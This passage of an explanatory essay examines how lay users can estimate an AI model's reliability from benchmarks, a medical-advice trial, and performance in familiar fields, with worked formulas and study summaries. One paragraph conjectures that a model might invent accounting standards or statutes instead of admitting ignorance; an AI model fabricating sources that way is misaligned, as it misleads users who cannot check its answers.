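The gaps on the bridge average 5 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, so CV² is 0.36, and 5 × 1.36 again gives 6.8. If the gaps were all equal, CV would be zero and the paradox would disappear.

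The full model replaces the bridge with a line of possible questions. The right answer changes along the line as a random walk, so questions that are closer together tend to have more similar answers. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them by drawing straight lines. In a gap of length *X*, its expected squared error at distance *d* from one end is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. This is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, and it averages *X*/6.

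Gans scatters the known points at random, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/*λ* and CV is 1, so users meet gaps that average 2/*λ*. Their expected error is 1/(3*λ*), twice the 1/(6*λ*) that a benchmark would show if it weighted every gap equally. Gans uses *q* for a user's tolerance for error, which is lower when more is at stake or when answers are harder to check. A user who can't see the gaps gains from relying on the AI for everything only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*). A user whose *q* is between 1/(6*λ*) and 1/(3*λ*) would adopt the AI because of the benchmark and, on average, lose.

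A user who could see the pylons would do much better, because they could cross the short spans and refuse the long ones. They would benefit from the AI even when relying on it for everything would be a mistake. But the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, so most people outside their own field are close to Gans's blind user.

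The bridge also shows how a model's score can rise without much benefit to its users. Suppose the builder has one spare pylon for each pair of spans. Putting it in the middle of the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, while putting it in the middle of the 2-metre span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8. The engineer's average falls from 5 metres to 3.3 in both cases, but the walker's falls from 6.8 to 3.6 in the first case and only to 6.6 in the second. A developer can therefore raise a benchmark score by the same amount by fixing a serious weakness or by improving what the model already did well.

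Doubling the number of pylons everywhere shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Gans offers this as an explanation for why models still make surprising mistakes as their scores improve.

### How far to believe the bridge

Several of the model's simplifying assumptions matter little. Real questions don't lie along a line, for example, but Gans argues that the paradox also holds in more dimensions. The factor of two is harder to generalize because it applies to squared error on a numerical scale. It doesn't mean that a language model that gets 10% of test questions wrong will get 20% wrong in use.

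The direction of the effect depends on two assumptions that could easily be false. Gans assumes that users' questions fall evenly along the line and that a benchmark gives each gap about the same weight, regardless of length. But people often ask about common illnesses and ordinary leases, subjects on which models have a great deal of text to learn from. A walker who spent 80% of the time on the short spans would experience an average span of 3.2 metres, better than the engineer's figure. People who write tests may also look for the long spans on purpose. A test that covered only the 8-metre spans would give a worse average than any ordinary walker experiences.

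The claim in Gans's later version is therefore safer to use, because it says that whether a benchmark overstates or understates a model's accuracy depends on the user's tasks. To test whether benchmarks usually overstate accuracy, researchers could have experts grade a model's answers to a random sample of questions from users' logs, then compare the error rate with the same model's benchmark result. They would also need to check whether the most common kinds of question have the most errors.

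There is evidence that the mix of tasks in tests differs from the mix in actual use. In *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, Zora Z. Wang and colleagues matched tasks in benchmarks for AI agents to statistics on the work Americans do. The benchmarks leaned towards software development, while most people's work is more varied. The average score therefore needs reweighting, but the mismatch alone isn't enough to tell whether the score would rise or fall, because models might do the neglected work better or worse than programming.

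### Hard tests and ordinary questions

Many tests contain only questions chosen for difficulty. Suppose test writers draft 1,000 questions and a model gets 900 right. They keep the 100 it missed and 100 of the others, to separate strong models from weak ones. The model now scores 50%, although it would correctly answer 90% of questions like the original drafts. AA-Omniscience also uses questions chosen for difficulty, so a reader with an ordinary question should adjust its figure upwards.

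Adjusting the odds is better than adding percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's reliability of 76% on AA-Omniscience means odds of about 3.2 to 1 that a definite answer is right. If those odds were three times as high on ordinary questions, its reliability would rise 14 points to 90%. Tripling the odds for Gemini 4 Carbon would raise its reliability from 93% to 98%, whereas adding 14 points would give an impossible 107%. In the testing formula that Desai and colleagues used, each step down in difficulty also multiplies the odds, by about 2.7.

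The factor of three is only an illustration, and the true factor could be much larger or smaller. On two tests of expert-level questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% (GPQA Diamond) and 57.2% with tools (Humanity's Last Exam), so its odds of a right answer were almost 20 times higher on the first. Some of that difference comes from mistakes in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam and from its wider range of subjects, but two tests that a layperson would call equally hard can still give very different scores.

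Some questions that seem simple don't justify raising the score. For example, few documents may state how long a landlord in a small town has to return a deposit, and the rule may have changed since the model was trained. Questions about rare diseases and recent tax changes have the same problem. How hard a question is for the model depends more on how much text covers the subject than on how much a person would have to study.

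A test's rules can also make its questions harder than they would be in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test restricted the models in ways no patient would. The models had to pick one of four letters, could not ask clarifying questions, and had instructions that kept them from using some of what they knew.

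Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared exam-style and patient-style prompts on five newer models, including GPT-5.2. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam format and 70.1% with patient-style messages. About 30% of the patient-style answers were still wrong, so the format explains only part of the failure. The prompts also came from researchers, who know what a patient ought to mention.

### Whether the model can search

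AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, but many people use apps that search the web before answering. Searching should make answers more reliable when a clear and correct page exists, because the model only has to find it and read it properly. But if the search turns up an outdated page, or one about another country's law, the model may get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory.

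A rough calculation shows how much a model's accuracy depends on the question. Suppose a model is right 76% of the time from memory, 97% when it finds a good page, and 30% when it finds a misleading one.

| Question | Finds a good page | Finds a misleading page | Finds nothing useful | Reliability with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 70% | 5% | 25% | 88% |
| Poorly documented | 20% | 20% | 60% | 71% |

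These percentages are invented, but the reversal could happen with real ones. Search helps most with questions whose answers are stated plainly in many places. It gives less reason to trust an answer on a local or disputed point, where the tenant most needs help.

To measure the effect of documents, researchers have to give a model the same questions with and without them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) does this for medical questions, with GPT-5 and four open-weight models. With documents, the models had to answer only from the retrieved passages and list the ones they used. A consumer app may instead combine retrieved passages with what its model learned in training, so measurements of this kind apply only roughly to it.

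For a reader whose app does search, a score from a test without search is probably too low on well-documented questions.

### The person asking

Test questions contain everything needed to answer them, but patients have to decide what to mention and may not know which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the difference this makes in an Oxford-led randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

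Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and history, as a real patient's story would.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a course of action, and named the conditions that had led them to it. Each group gave 600 responses.

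They also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' answers to that text with what the models told participants.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

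With any of the three models, fewer than 34.5% of participants' responses named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group did about as well on the course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 47% and 33%. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the trial, told Science News that "people struggle to get useful advice" from a system that has the medical knowledge (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

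Models mentioned a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in about 69% when talking with a participant. Much of this drop came from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only some of the relevant details. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

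The remaining loss, from 69% to less than 34.5%, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. So participants chose from the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent the model very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow replies.

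Command R+ searches the web before it answers, and its users did no better than users of the other two models. It mentioned relevant conditions slightly more often in conversation, but the margins of error overlap. The three models differ in many other ways, so the trial can't isolate the effect of search.

### Why exam scores miss the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored at least 60%, the pass mark for humans, but their scores were only weakly related to how well participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

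When another language model played the patients, it chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both better than the real participants. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, their choices of action were either all right or all wrong across ten attempts. A high score with simulated patients is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do with real ones.

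In the trial, the gap between the models and their users was about 60 points for naming a condition, but only 12 or 13 for choosing what to do. The smaller gap is more important, because a patient who goes to the right place for care can often leave the diagnosis to the doctor there. The larger gap may also be partly due to the scoring. A response needed only one relevant condition to be correct, so if the models gave longer lists than the participants did, they had more chances to include one.

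The participants also read about symptoms instead of feeling them, which may have made them less careful about what they told the model. A real patient could answer follow-up questions that the scenario didn't cover. But fear or pain could also make a real conversation go worse.

### Newer models and real patients

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three of its models are now old. They named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given all the details of a case, so most of the failures with users were not due to gaps in the models' medical knowledge. Newer models know more medicine, but to help users more they would have to ask for missing facts and make their main recommendation hard to overlook. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether their users would benefit.

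A chatbot that conducts the interview itself could reduce the first of these losses. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital. The results are encouraging about safety under supervision, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved patients' understanding of their condition.

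*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a much larger trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, addresses the comparison directly. The registration lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. Participants read a case and make a first guess, then use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. According to a copy of the registration on Syfrah, the researchers planned to compare people working with the model against the model alone and against doctors. Recording the first guess usefully adds to the Oxford design by showing whether each person's answer got better or worse after using the model or search engine.

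### Allowing for what you leave out

The Oxford figures come from old models, so they can't be used to correct a current model's score, but they do show which questions need a correction. A score from a test of short factual questions needs little change for a question like how lithium leaves the body, which is complete as it stands. It needs more for a question like what to take for a sore back, because the right answer depends on facts that only the patient can supply.

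Let *r* be the model's reliability when it has all the facts that matter, *m* the chance that the reader has left one out, and *r′* the reliability when that happens. Then:

reliability for this reader = (1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *r′*

Suppose the patient starts from Gemini 4 Carbon's 93% and raises it to 98% because the question is ordinary. If the patient has a one in four chance of forgetting to mention a fact such as the lithium, and the answer is then right only half the time, the chance of a right answer is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 86%. The same steps take Claude Fable 5.1 from 90% to 80%. With these figures, leaving out a fact lowers the chance of a right answer more than choosing the weaker model would.

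The patient has some control over *m*. When the models in Bean and colleagues' trial did well on their own, they had received the patient's symptoms, medical history and habits. A patient who types out the same details, including every medicine, brings the model much closer to the conditions in which evaluators test it. Likewise, the tenant can give the town, the date of the lease and the exact wording of the deposit clause. The trial covered only health, so the loss in legal questions could be quite different, but a model can't apply a local rule unless the tenant says where they live.

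## What performance in a field you know says about one you do not

Sometimes a reader finds no usable score, because nobody has tested their kind of question or the only result is for a different model. They may still have seen how the model performs in a field they know well. Suppose the tenant is an accountant who uses the model at work. The tenant can recognise a wrong answer about depreciation, and after a few weeks knows roughly how often the model gives one. How far the tenant can use that experience to judge the model's answers about the lease depends on transfer, the extent to which performance in one field predicts performance in another.

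### Gell-Mann amnesia

In a speech, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described people reading a newspaper article on a subject they know well, which for him was show business. They see that the journalist has understood so little that the story reverses cause and effect, as if wet streets caused rain. They are exasperated or amused, then turn to the international news and believe it. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and, he admitted, because a famous name made the effect sound more important.

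*Gell-Mann checks*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a mistake in one subject is a reason to trust a source less on others only if the source treats every subject in the same way. Its example is a philosophy teacher who talked sensibly about philosophy but badly misunderstood nuclear power. The post's author at first concluded that everything the teacher had said might be nonsense, but a philosophy teacher has no particular reason to understand reactors. It is fairer to judge a newspaper this way if it claims the same rigour on every page, though a mistake in a field that outsiders find hard to enter is still weaker evidence against it than a mistake in economics would be.

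The post still includes a weaker version of the check. Someone who lectures on a subject without noticing that they are confused about it may well do the same in other subjects, including their own field.

A language model meets the post's condition only in part. The same program answers the accountant's questions about both depreciation and the lease, whereas a newspaper has different reporters for different pages. But it learned each subject from whatever text was available, and there is far more text about depreciation than about one town's rules on deposits. Its habits may carry over better than its knowledge. If it invents an accounting standard instead of admitting that it doesn't know one, that is a reason to expect it to invent statutes too. This is a conjecture, and the evidence below covers how often models are right, not how they behave when they don't know.

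### How people generalise from what they have seen

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 of them the subjects in MMLU and the rest from a set designed to be difficult for language models.

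When questions were paired at random, people usually left their estimate unchanged. They seemed to regard most questions as irrelevant to each other, so the researchers had to search for pairs that would change people's minds. A fairly small language model could learn to predict these changes from the wording of the questions.

People can misjudge a model when its abilities don't follow the pattern they expect. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user soon finds out that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic. The same user sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus and wrongly assumes it can do single-variable calculus too.

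If this user asks the stronger model 100 questions of each kind, 200 answers will be right and 100 wrong. The weaker model, which gets only the 100 arithmetic questions, will answer them all correctly. The stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can, but the user is worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Vafa and colleagues found the same thing when they estimated how real models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did a lot of harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a short exchange made people too confident in them. Those models are now old, but the argument applies to any model that fails where people don't expect it to.

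People expect a language model to struggle with the same problems that people do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to a group of people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder than the others for ChatGPT. Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. Their predictions for ChatGPT should have stayed level as the problems got harder for humans, but they fell about half as steeply as their predictions for a person.

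Participants also drew the wrong conclusions from what they saw, because ChatGPT's mistakes had nothing to do with how hard people find a problem. A failure on an easy problem lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised their opinion more than a success on an easy one. Judging a person this way is sensible, since someone who can't add fractions probably can't solve equations.

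In a further experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or the AI should do a problem. Humans got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which gives an average of 72%, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants gave everything to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. A human-like manner seems to encourage people to assume that an AI that is better than humans at one kind of problem is also better at others.

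Projection can also make people rely on a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot, had misunderstood the question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but a person might make that mistake. Advice on baby food is equally useless and much stranger. Trust fell 75% more after strange mistakes than after understandable ones. Of the people who saw strange mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. But most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and a strange mistake was no more a sign of a bad chatbot than an understandable one.

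This reaction doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 people use a diagram-drawing AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder tasks. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This doesn't rule out a small effect, and people may have different expectations for diagrams than for mathematics or parenting advice.

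These experiments mostly stay within one kind of work. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied 240 people across three kinds: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. They scripted the AI's output to have a fixed accuracy in each. Each participant decided 30 times whether to accept the output or do the work themselves, and reported how accurate they thought the AI was.

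People's beliefs about the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. Those whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at only about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A person who finished the grammar task with too high an opinion of the AI would therefore start the travel task with too high an opinion and be slow to correct it.

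Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to reset their beliefs about the AI's accuracy for each new task. That seems too strict, because the participants didn't know how accuracy in one task related to accuracy in another. If systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning, a user can reasonably carry over some of their beliefs from one to the other. How much depends on how strongly performance in different fields is correlated.

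### Do fields move together?

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. It covers the 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks, which ranged from academic knowledge to customer service in banking. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.79, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two benchmarks rank the models identically.

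A standard way to summarise such a table is to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. Zhu first rescaled each of the twelve benchmarks to have a variance of 1, giving a total variance of 12. The best weighted sum had a variance of 9.53, so a single number for each model accounts for 79.4% of the variation in all twelve scores.

Much of this pattern comes from newer models being better at nearly everything, so it is weaker support for judging a model's law by its accounting than it seems. Release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is very uncertain and the true fall could be zero. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct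 validity in large language model evaluations*, found something similar in an older collection of results, where the dominant factor seemed to be mostly a stand-in for model size. The tenant already knows that a current model is better than one from 2023, but that doesn't show whether this particular model, having done well at accounting, will also do well on leases.

*One Capability or Many?* also tested how well models' scores on other benchmarks predicted their scores on one that Zhu had held back. For the four benchmarks that imitate professional work, an average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three numbers to summarize each model instead of one raised this to 81%. So models have particular strengths that an overall score misses, but allowing for them improved the predictions only slightly.

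Some of those strengths depend on the developer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 179 models a single capability number and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty, then compares the scores these predict with the actual scores. The predictions were close for benchmarks with many results. But Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding test and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A programmer who judged a Claude model of that period by its code would have overestimated its ability with images.

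*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures by subject. It analyses the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. Correlations between pairs of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. The paper also estimates each model's overall ability and compares the resulting ranking of models with their ranking in each subject.

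| Subject | Rank correlation with overall ability |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 |
| Professional accounting | 0.995 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Professional medicine | 0.988 |
| College chemistry | 0.964 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

On these figures, accounting would be an excellent guide to law and medicine, and nearly every other subject would be a poor guide to college mathematics. But the highest correlations look better than they are, for two reasons. The method pulls each subject's estimates towards the overall ability to make up for short tests, so a correlation of 1.000 partly reflects the method. About 98% of the models were also community-made variants of a few original models, typically small ones far behind those people use today.

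Correlations between scores in different fields also depend on how much the models differ in ability. A set that runs from very weak models to fairly strong ones will show high correlations, because the gap in overall ability is much wider than any model's advantage in one subject. Two leading models are close in overall ability, so their strengths in particular subjects can change which one is ahead from field to field, as happened in the original AA-Omniscience study.

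The low figure for college mathematics may also partly reflect guessing. On most of the questions in high school mathematics and abstract algebra, fewer than half of the models chose the right one of four answers. If models are mostly guessing, luck will strongly affect how they rank.

### Why coding may be a better guide than science

A correlation is the same in both directions, but one measure may predict another better than the reverse. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts how it will do on harder ones. The researchers collected transcripts, which are records of the model's reasoning, messages and tool use, and kept only those that ended in a correct answer. A language model compared transcripts from two models on the same problem and chose the more capable model. The researchers used many such comparisons,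 along with the known ability of older models, to predict each new model's ability on problems it had not yet attempted.

They then used transcripts from one field to predict ability in another. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better. The baseline is the error from assuming each new model is as good as the average older one.

| Ability to predict | Baseline | From the field's own transcripts | From another field |
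|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.31 (coding or cybersecurity) |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 (coding or cybersecurity) |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 2.52 (mathematics), 1.59 (science) |

Coding transcripts predicted mathematics and science about as well as those fields' own transcripts did. But mathematics transcripts predicted coding no better than the baseline did, and science transcripts did not predict it significantly better.

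The cause may be the length of the tasks rather than their subject matter. The coding and cybersecurity problems required many steps and the use of tools, while the mathematics and science problems needed only an answer. Longer tasks give a model more chances to show planning, checking and recovery from mistakes, so they may reveal more than short answers in any subject. The researchers point out that separating the two explanations would require long and short tasks in the same field. The predictions also covered only sixteen models. If length is the cause, the accountant would learn more from watching the model reconcile a set of accounts than from asking it for twenty definitions.

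The study also shows that this kind of prediction can fail when models change. In early 2025, judges that had learned from earlier models badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Experience with an older model is therefore weaker evidence about a newer one, even in the same field.

### The same ranking, but different reliability

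The correlations in these studies measure how models compare with each other, not how often any one model is right. If every model's score in law fell by 30 points, the correlation between law and accounting would not change.

The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted makes the reason clear. It is the testing formula that Desai and colleagues used, applied to whole benchmarks, with *s* setting how steeply scores rise with capability:

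score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (capability − difficulty)))

One number per model determines how the models rank on every benchmark. But a model's score also depends on the benchmark's difficulty, which can vary greatly. In the table's invented example, leases are 2.54 units more difficult than accounting and *s* is 1.

| Model | Right in accounting | Right about leases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
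| B | 90% | 42% |
| C | 80% | 24% |

The models rank in the same order in both fields, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.98. A tenant who chose model A because it was best at accounting would therefore also have chosen the best model for leases. But if the tenant also expected it to be right about leases 95% of the time, they would accept 40 wrong answers in every hundred instead of the 5 they expected.

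The MMLU results show that real subjects differ in this way. For every marketing question, more than half of the models answered correctly, while for most high school mathematics questions, more than half answered incorrectly. Even so, the models' ranking in high school mathematics correlated at 0.886 with their overall ability.

It is therefore reasonable to choose between models by comparing their performance in a familiar field. If one model clearly beats another at accounting, it is probably the better choice for the lease, unless there is reason to think its developer concentrated on accounting. To estimate how often the chosen model will be right about leases, the tenant also needs to know how much harder leases are than accounting.

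You can estimate how much harder one field is than another from a different model's scores, if they cover both fields. Suppose the tenant has seen model A get 95% right in accounting and finds published results only for model B, which scored 90% in accounting and 42% on leases. Model B's odds of being right fell from 9 to 1 in accounting to about 0.72 to 1 on leases, a factor of roughly 12.4. Dividing model A's odds of 19 to 1 by the same factor gives about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. This estimate is rough because the method works only if both fields have the same *s* and neither model has a special strength in one of them, but it is still much better than assuming 95%.

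### Predicting an untested task from a profile of abilities

If a field has no scores for any model, you can instead ask which abilities a task requires and whether the model has them. Human intuition is not a safe guide to this, because a 2024 paper in Nature found that language models made errors on tasks that people find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux give the well-known example from that period of ChatGPT, which had passed an MBA exam but could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Current models are much better, but these errors showed that researchers have to measure how hard a task is for a model instead of assuming it.

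*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). A language model rates every question in a large collection of benchmarks, using written scales that describe how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a question demands. The researchers then give those questions to the model they are studying and see how its success changes as each demand rises. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that a second program, called an assessor, can use the ratings to predict whether the model will succeed on an individual question before it answers.

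Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this with the high jump. An athlete's record of clearing 85% of all attempts is little help in predicting the next jump, because the bar may have been low, but if we know the athlete can clear two metres and no more, we can predict a failure at three. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with their calculus example.

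They applied the idea to office and manual work. From 22 benchmarks, they assembled 19,535 questions and had two language models rate how much each one demanded of 18 abilities, such as planning, working memory and understanding other people. The raters could not agree on two of the abilities, and many of the others tended to occur together, so the researchers ended up with eight groups. For each ability that a question requires, they calculated a margin:

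margin = log of the system's capability − the question's demand

The chance of a right answer rises with the margins by which a system's abilities exceed the question's demands, and the ability that falls furthest short has the most influence. The researchers inferred the capabilities of six Google and OpenAI systems from their answers. All six had similar profiles, strongest in memory for facts, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning and in combining information, not in knowledge.

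To find out what jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their work and divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. The suitability score multiplies the system's capabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight:

suitability = capability₁^weight₁ × capability₂^weight₂ × …

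Take an activity that depends 60% on memory for facts and 40% on planning. A system with levels of 100 for memory and 10 for planning scores 100^0.6 × 10^0.4, or about 40. Another with levels of 50 and 40 scores about 46, so it is the better choice despite knowing fewer facts. A score of 46 does not mean a 46% chance of success, and it can't show whether either system is good enough, because the employees said how important each ability was, not how high a level the work demanded. Prunty and colleagues present the score as a way to choose what to try out first.

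Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict success at work. The researchers tested the method on artificial systems they created with known abilities, and confirmed that it could recover those abilities. This shows that the calculation works if its assumptions hold, but they left testing it on real tasks for later.

The workplace profile also can't show the tenant whether a model knows the rule on deposits, because its single figure for memory for facts covers depreciation, lithium and deposit law alike. It could show that the model is weaker at planning a negotiation with the landlord than at recalling a rule. ADeLe's scales include knowledge as well as reasoning, so they are closer to what a reader outside their field needs.

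### Estimating reliability from your own record

A reader who has only a record in a familiar field can still make a rough estimate. It combines what the reader believed about the unfamiliar field at the start with a discounted count of what they have seen:

estimate = (prior right + *w* × answers seen to be right) ÷ (prior cases + *w* × answers checked)

The prior is the starting belief, written as if it came from cases the reader had already seen. The weight of each answer from the familiar field, *w*, ranges from 0, if the answer is no evidence about the unfamiliar field, to 1, if it counts as much as an answer from the unfamiliar field.

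Suppose the tenant first estimates that the model gets 7 in 10 questions about leases right, and weights that estimate as ten cases. The tenant then checks 20 of its answers on accounting and finds 19 right. If each accounting answer counts as much as an answer about leases, the new estimate for leases is (7 + 19) ÷ (10 + 20), or 87%. If each counts one fifth as much, it is (7 + 3.8) ÷ (10 + 4), or 77%.

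| Weight of each accounting answer | Estimate after 19 of 20 right | Estimate after 12 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| One fifth | 77% | 67% |
| 1 | 87% | 63% |

An excellent record in accounting therefore raises the estimate for leases by only seven points, and a poor one lowers it by three. The starting belief matters more, since the same 19 right answers would have given 63% instead of 77% if the tenant had started from 5 in 10. Looking for a better starting figure, such as the model's reliability on a mixed test, usually helps more than checking another twenty answers about accounting.

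The weight of one fifth is an illustration, because no study has measured the right weight for an ordinary user. A correlation of 0.9 between subjects does not justify a weight of 0.9, because it measures how similarly models rank in those subjects and ignores differences in difficulty. With a weight of one fifth, the tenant's belief about leases rises by 7 points when the record justifies a rise of 17 points for accounting, or about 4 points for every 10. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues carried over a similar amount, 3 or 4 points for every 10. That would be reasonable for loosely related fields but excessive for unrelated ones.

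A model's performance in a field you know should count for more when the other field calls for the same kind of work. Its accuracy on accounting standards is fairly good evidence of its accuracy on national tax law, since both consist of published rules that many websites explain. That accuracy is much weaker evidence of how well the model will answer questions about a town's deposit rules, and weaker still for whether a patient should change drugs.

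The formula needs a limit when the record is long. If the tenant checked 200 accounting answers and 190 were right, a weight of one fifth would raise the estimate to 90%, and checking more would move it towards 95%. But checking more accounting answers only gives a more exact measure of how good the model is at accounting, and can't reduce the uncertainty about how much harder leases are. One solution is to count the whole record as no more than, say, ten cases. If 95% of the accounting answers were right, the estimate would then stop at (7 + 9.5) ÷ 20, or 82.5%, however many the tenant checked.

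To keep a fair record, the tenant should decide in advance which answers to check and count them all, because people remember absurd mistakes and forget ordinary successes. Professionals may also ask a model harder questions in their own field than outside it, in which case the record would understate how well the model answers simple questions elsewhere.

People also tend to give more of the relevant details when they ask about a field they know, which works in the opposite direction. An accountant asking about depreciation knows to mention the asset type, purchase date and applicable accounting standard. The same person may not realise that the answer about the deposit depends on whether the landlord lives in the building. Participants in the Oxford trial of medical advice often left out important details in the same way. Some of the model's success in a familiar field is therefore due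 to the person asking, and does not carry over to an unfamiliar one.

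## Checks a reader without expertise can run

A score, adjusted to the question, gives the same probability to every answer of its kind, right or wrong. A check can move the estimate for a single answer. How far it moves depends on how much more often right answers pass the check than wrong ones:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the answer is right ÷ chance of this result if it is wrong)

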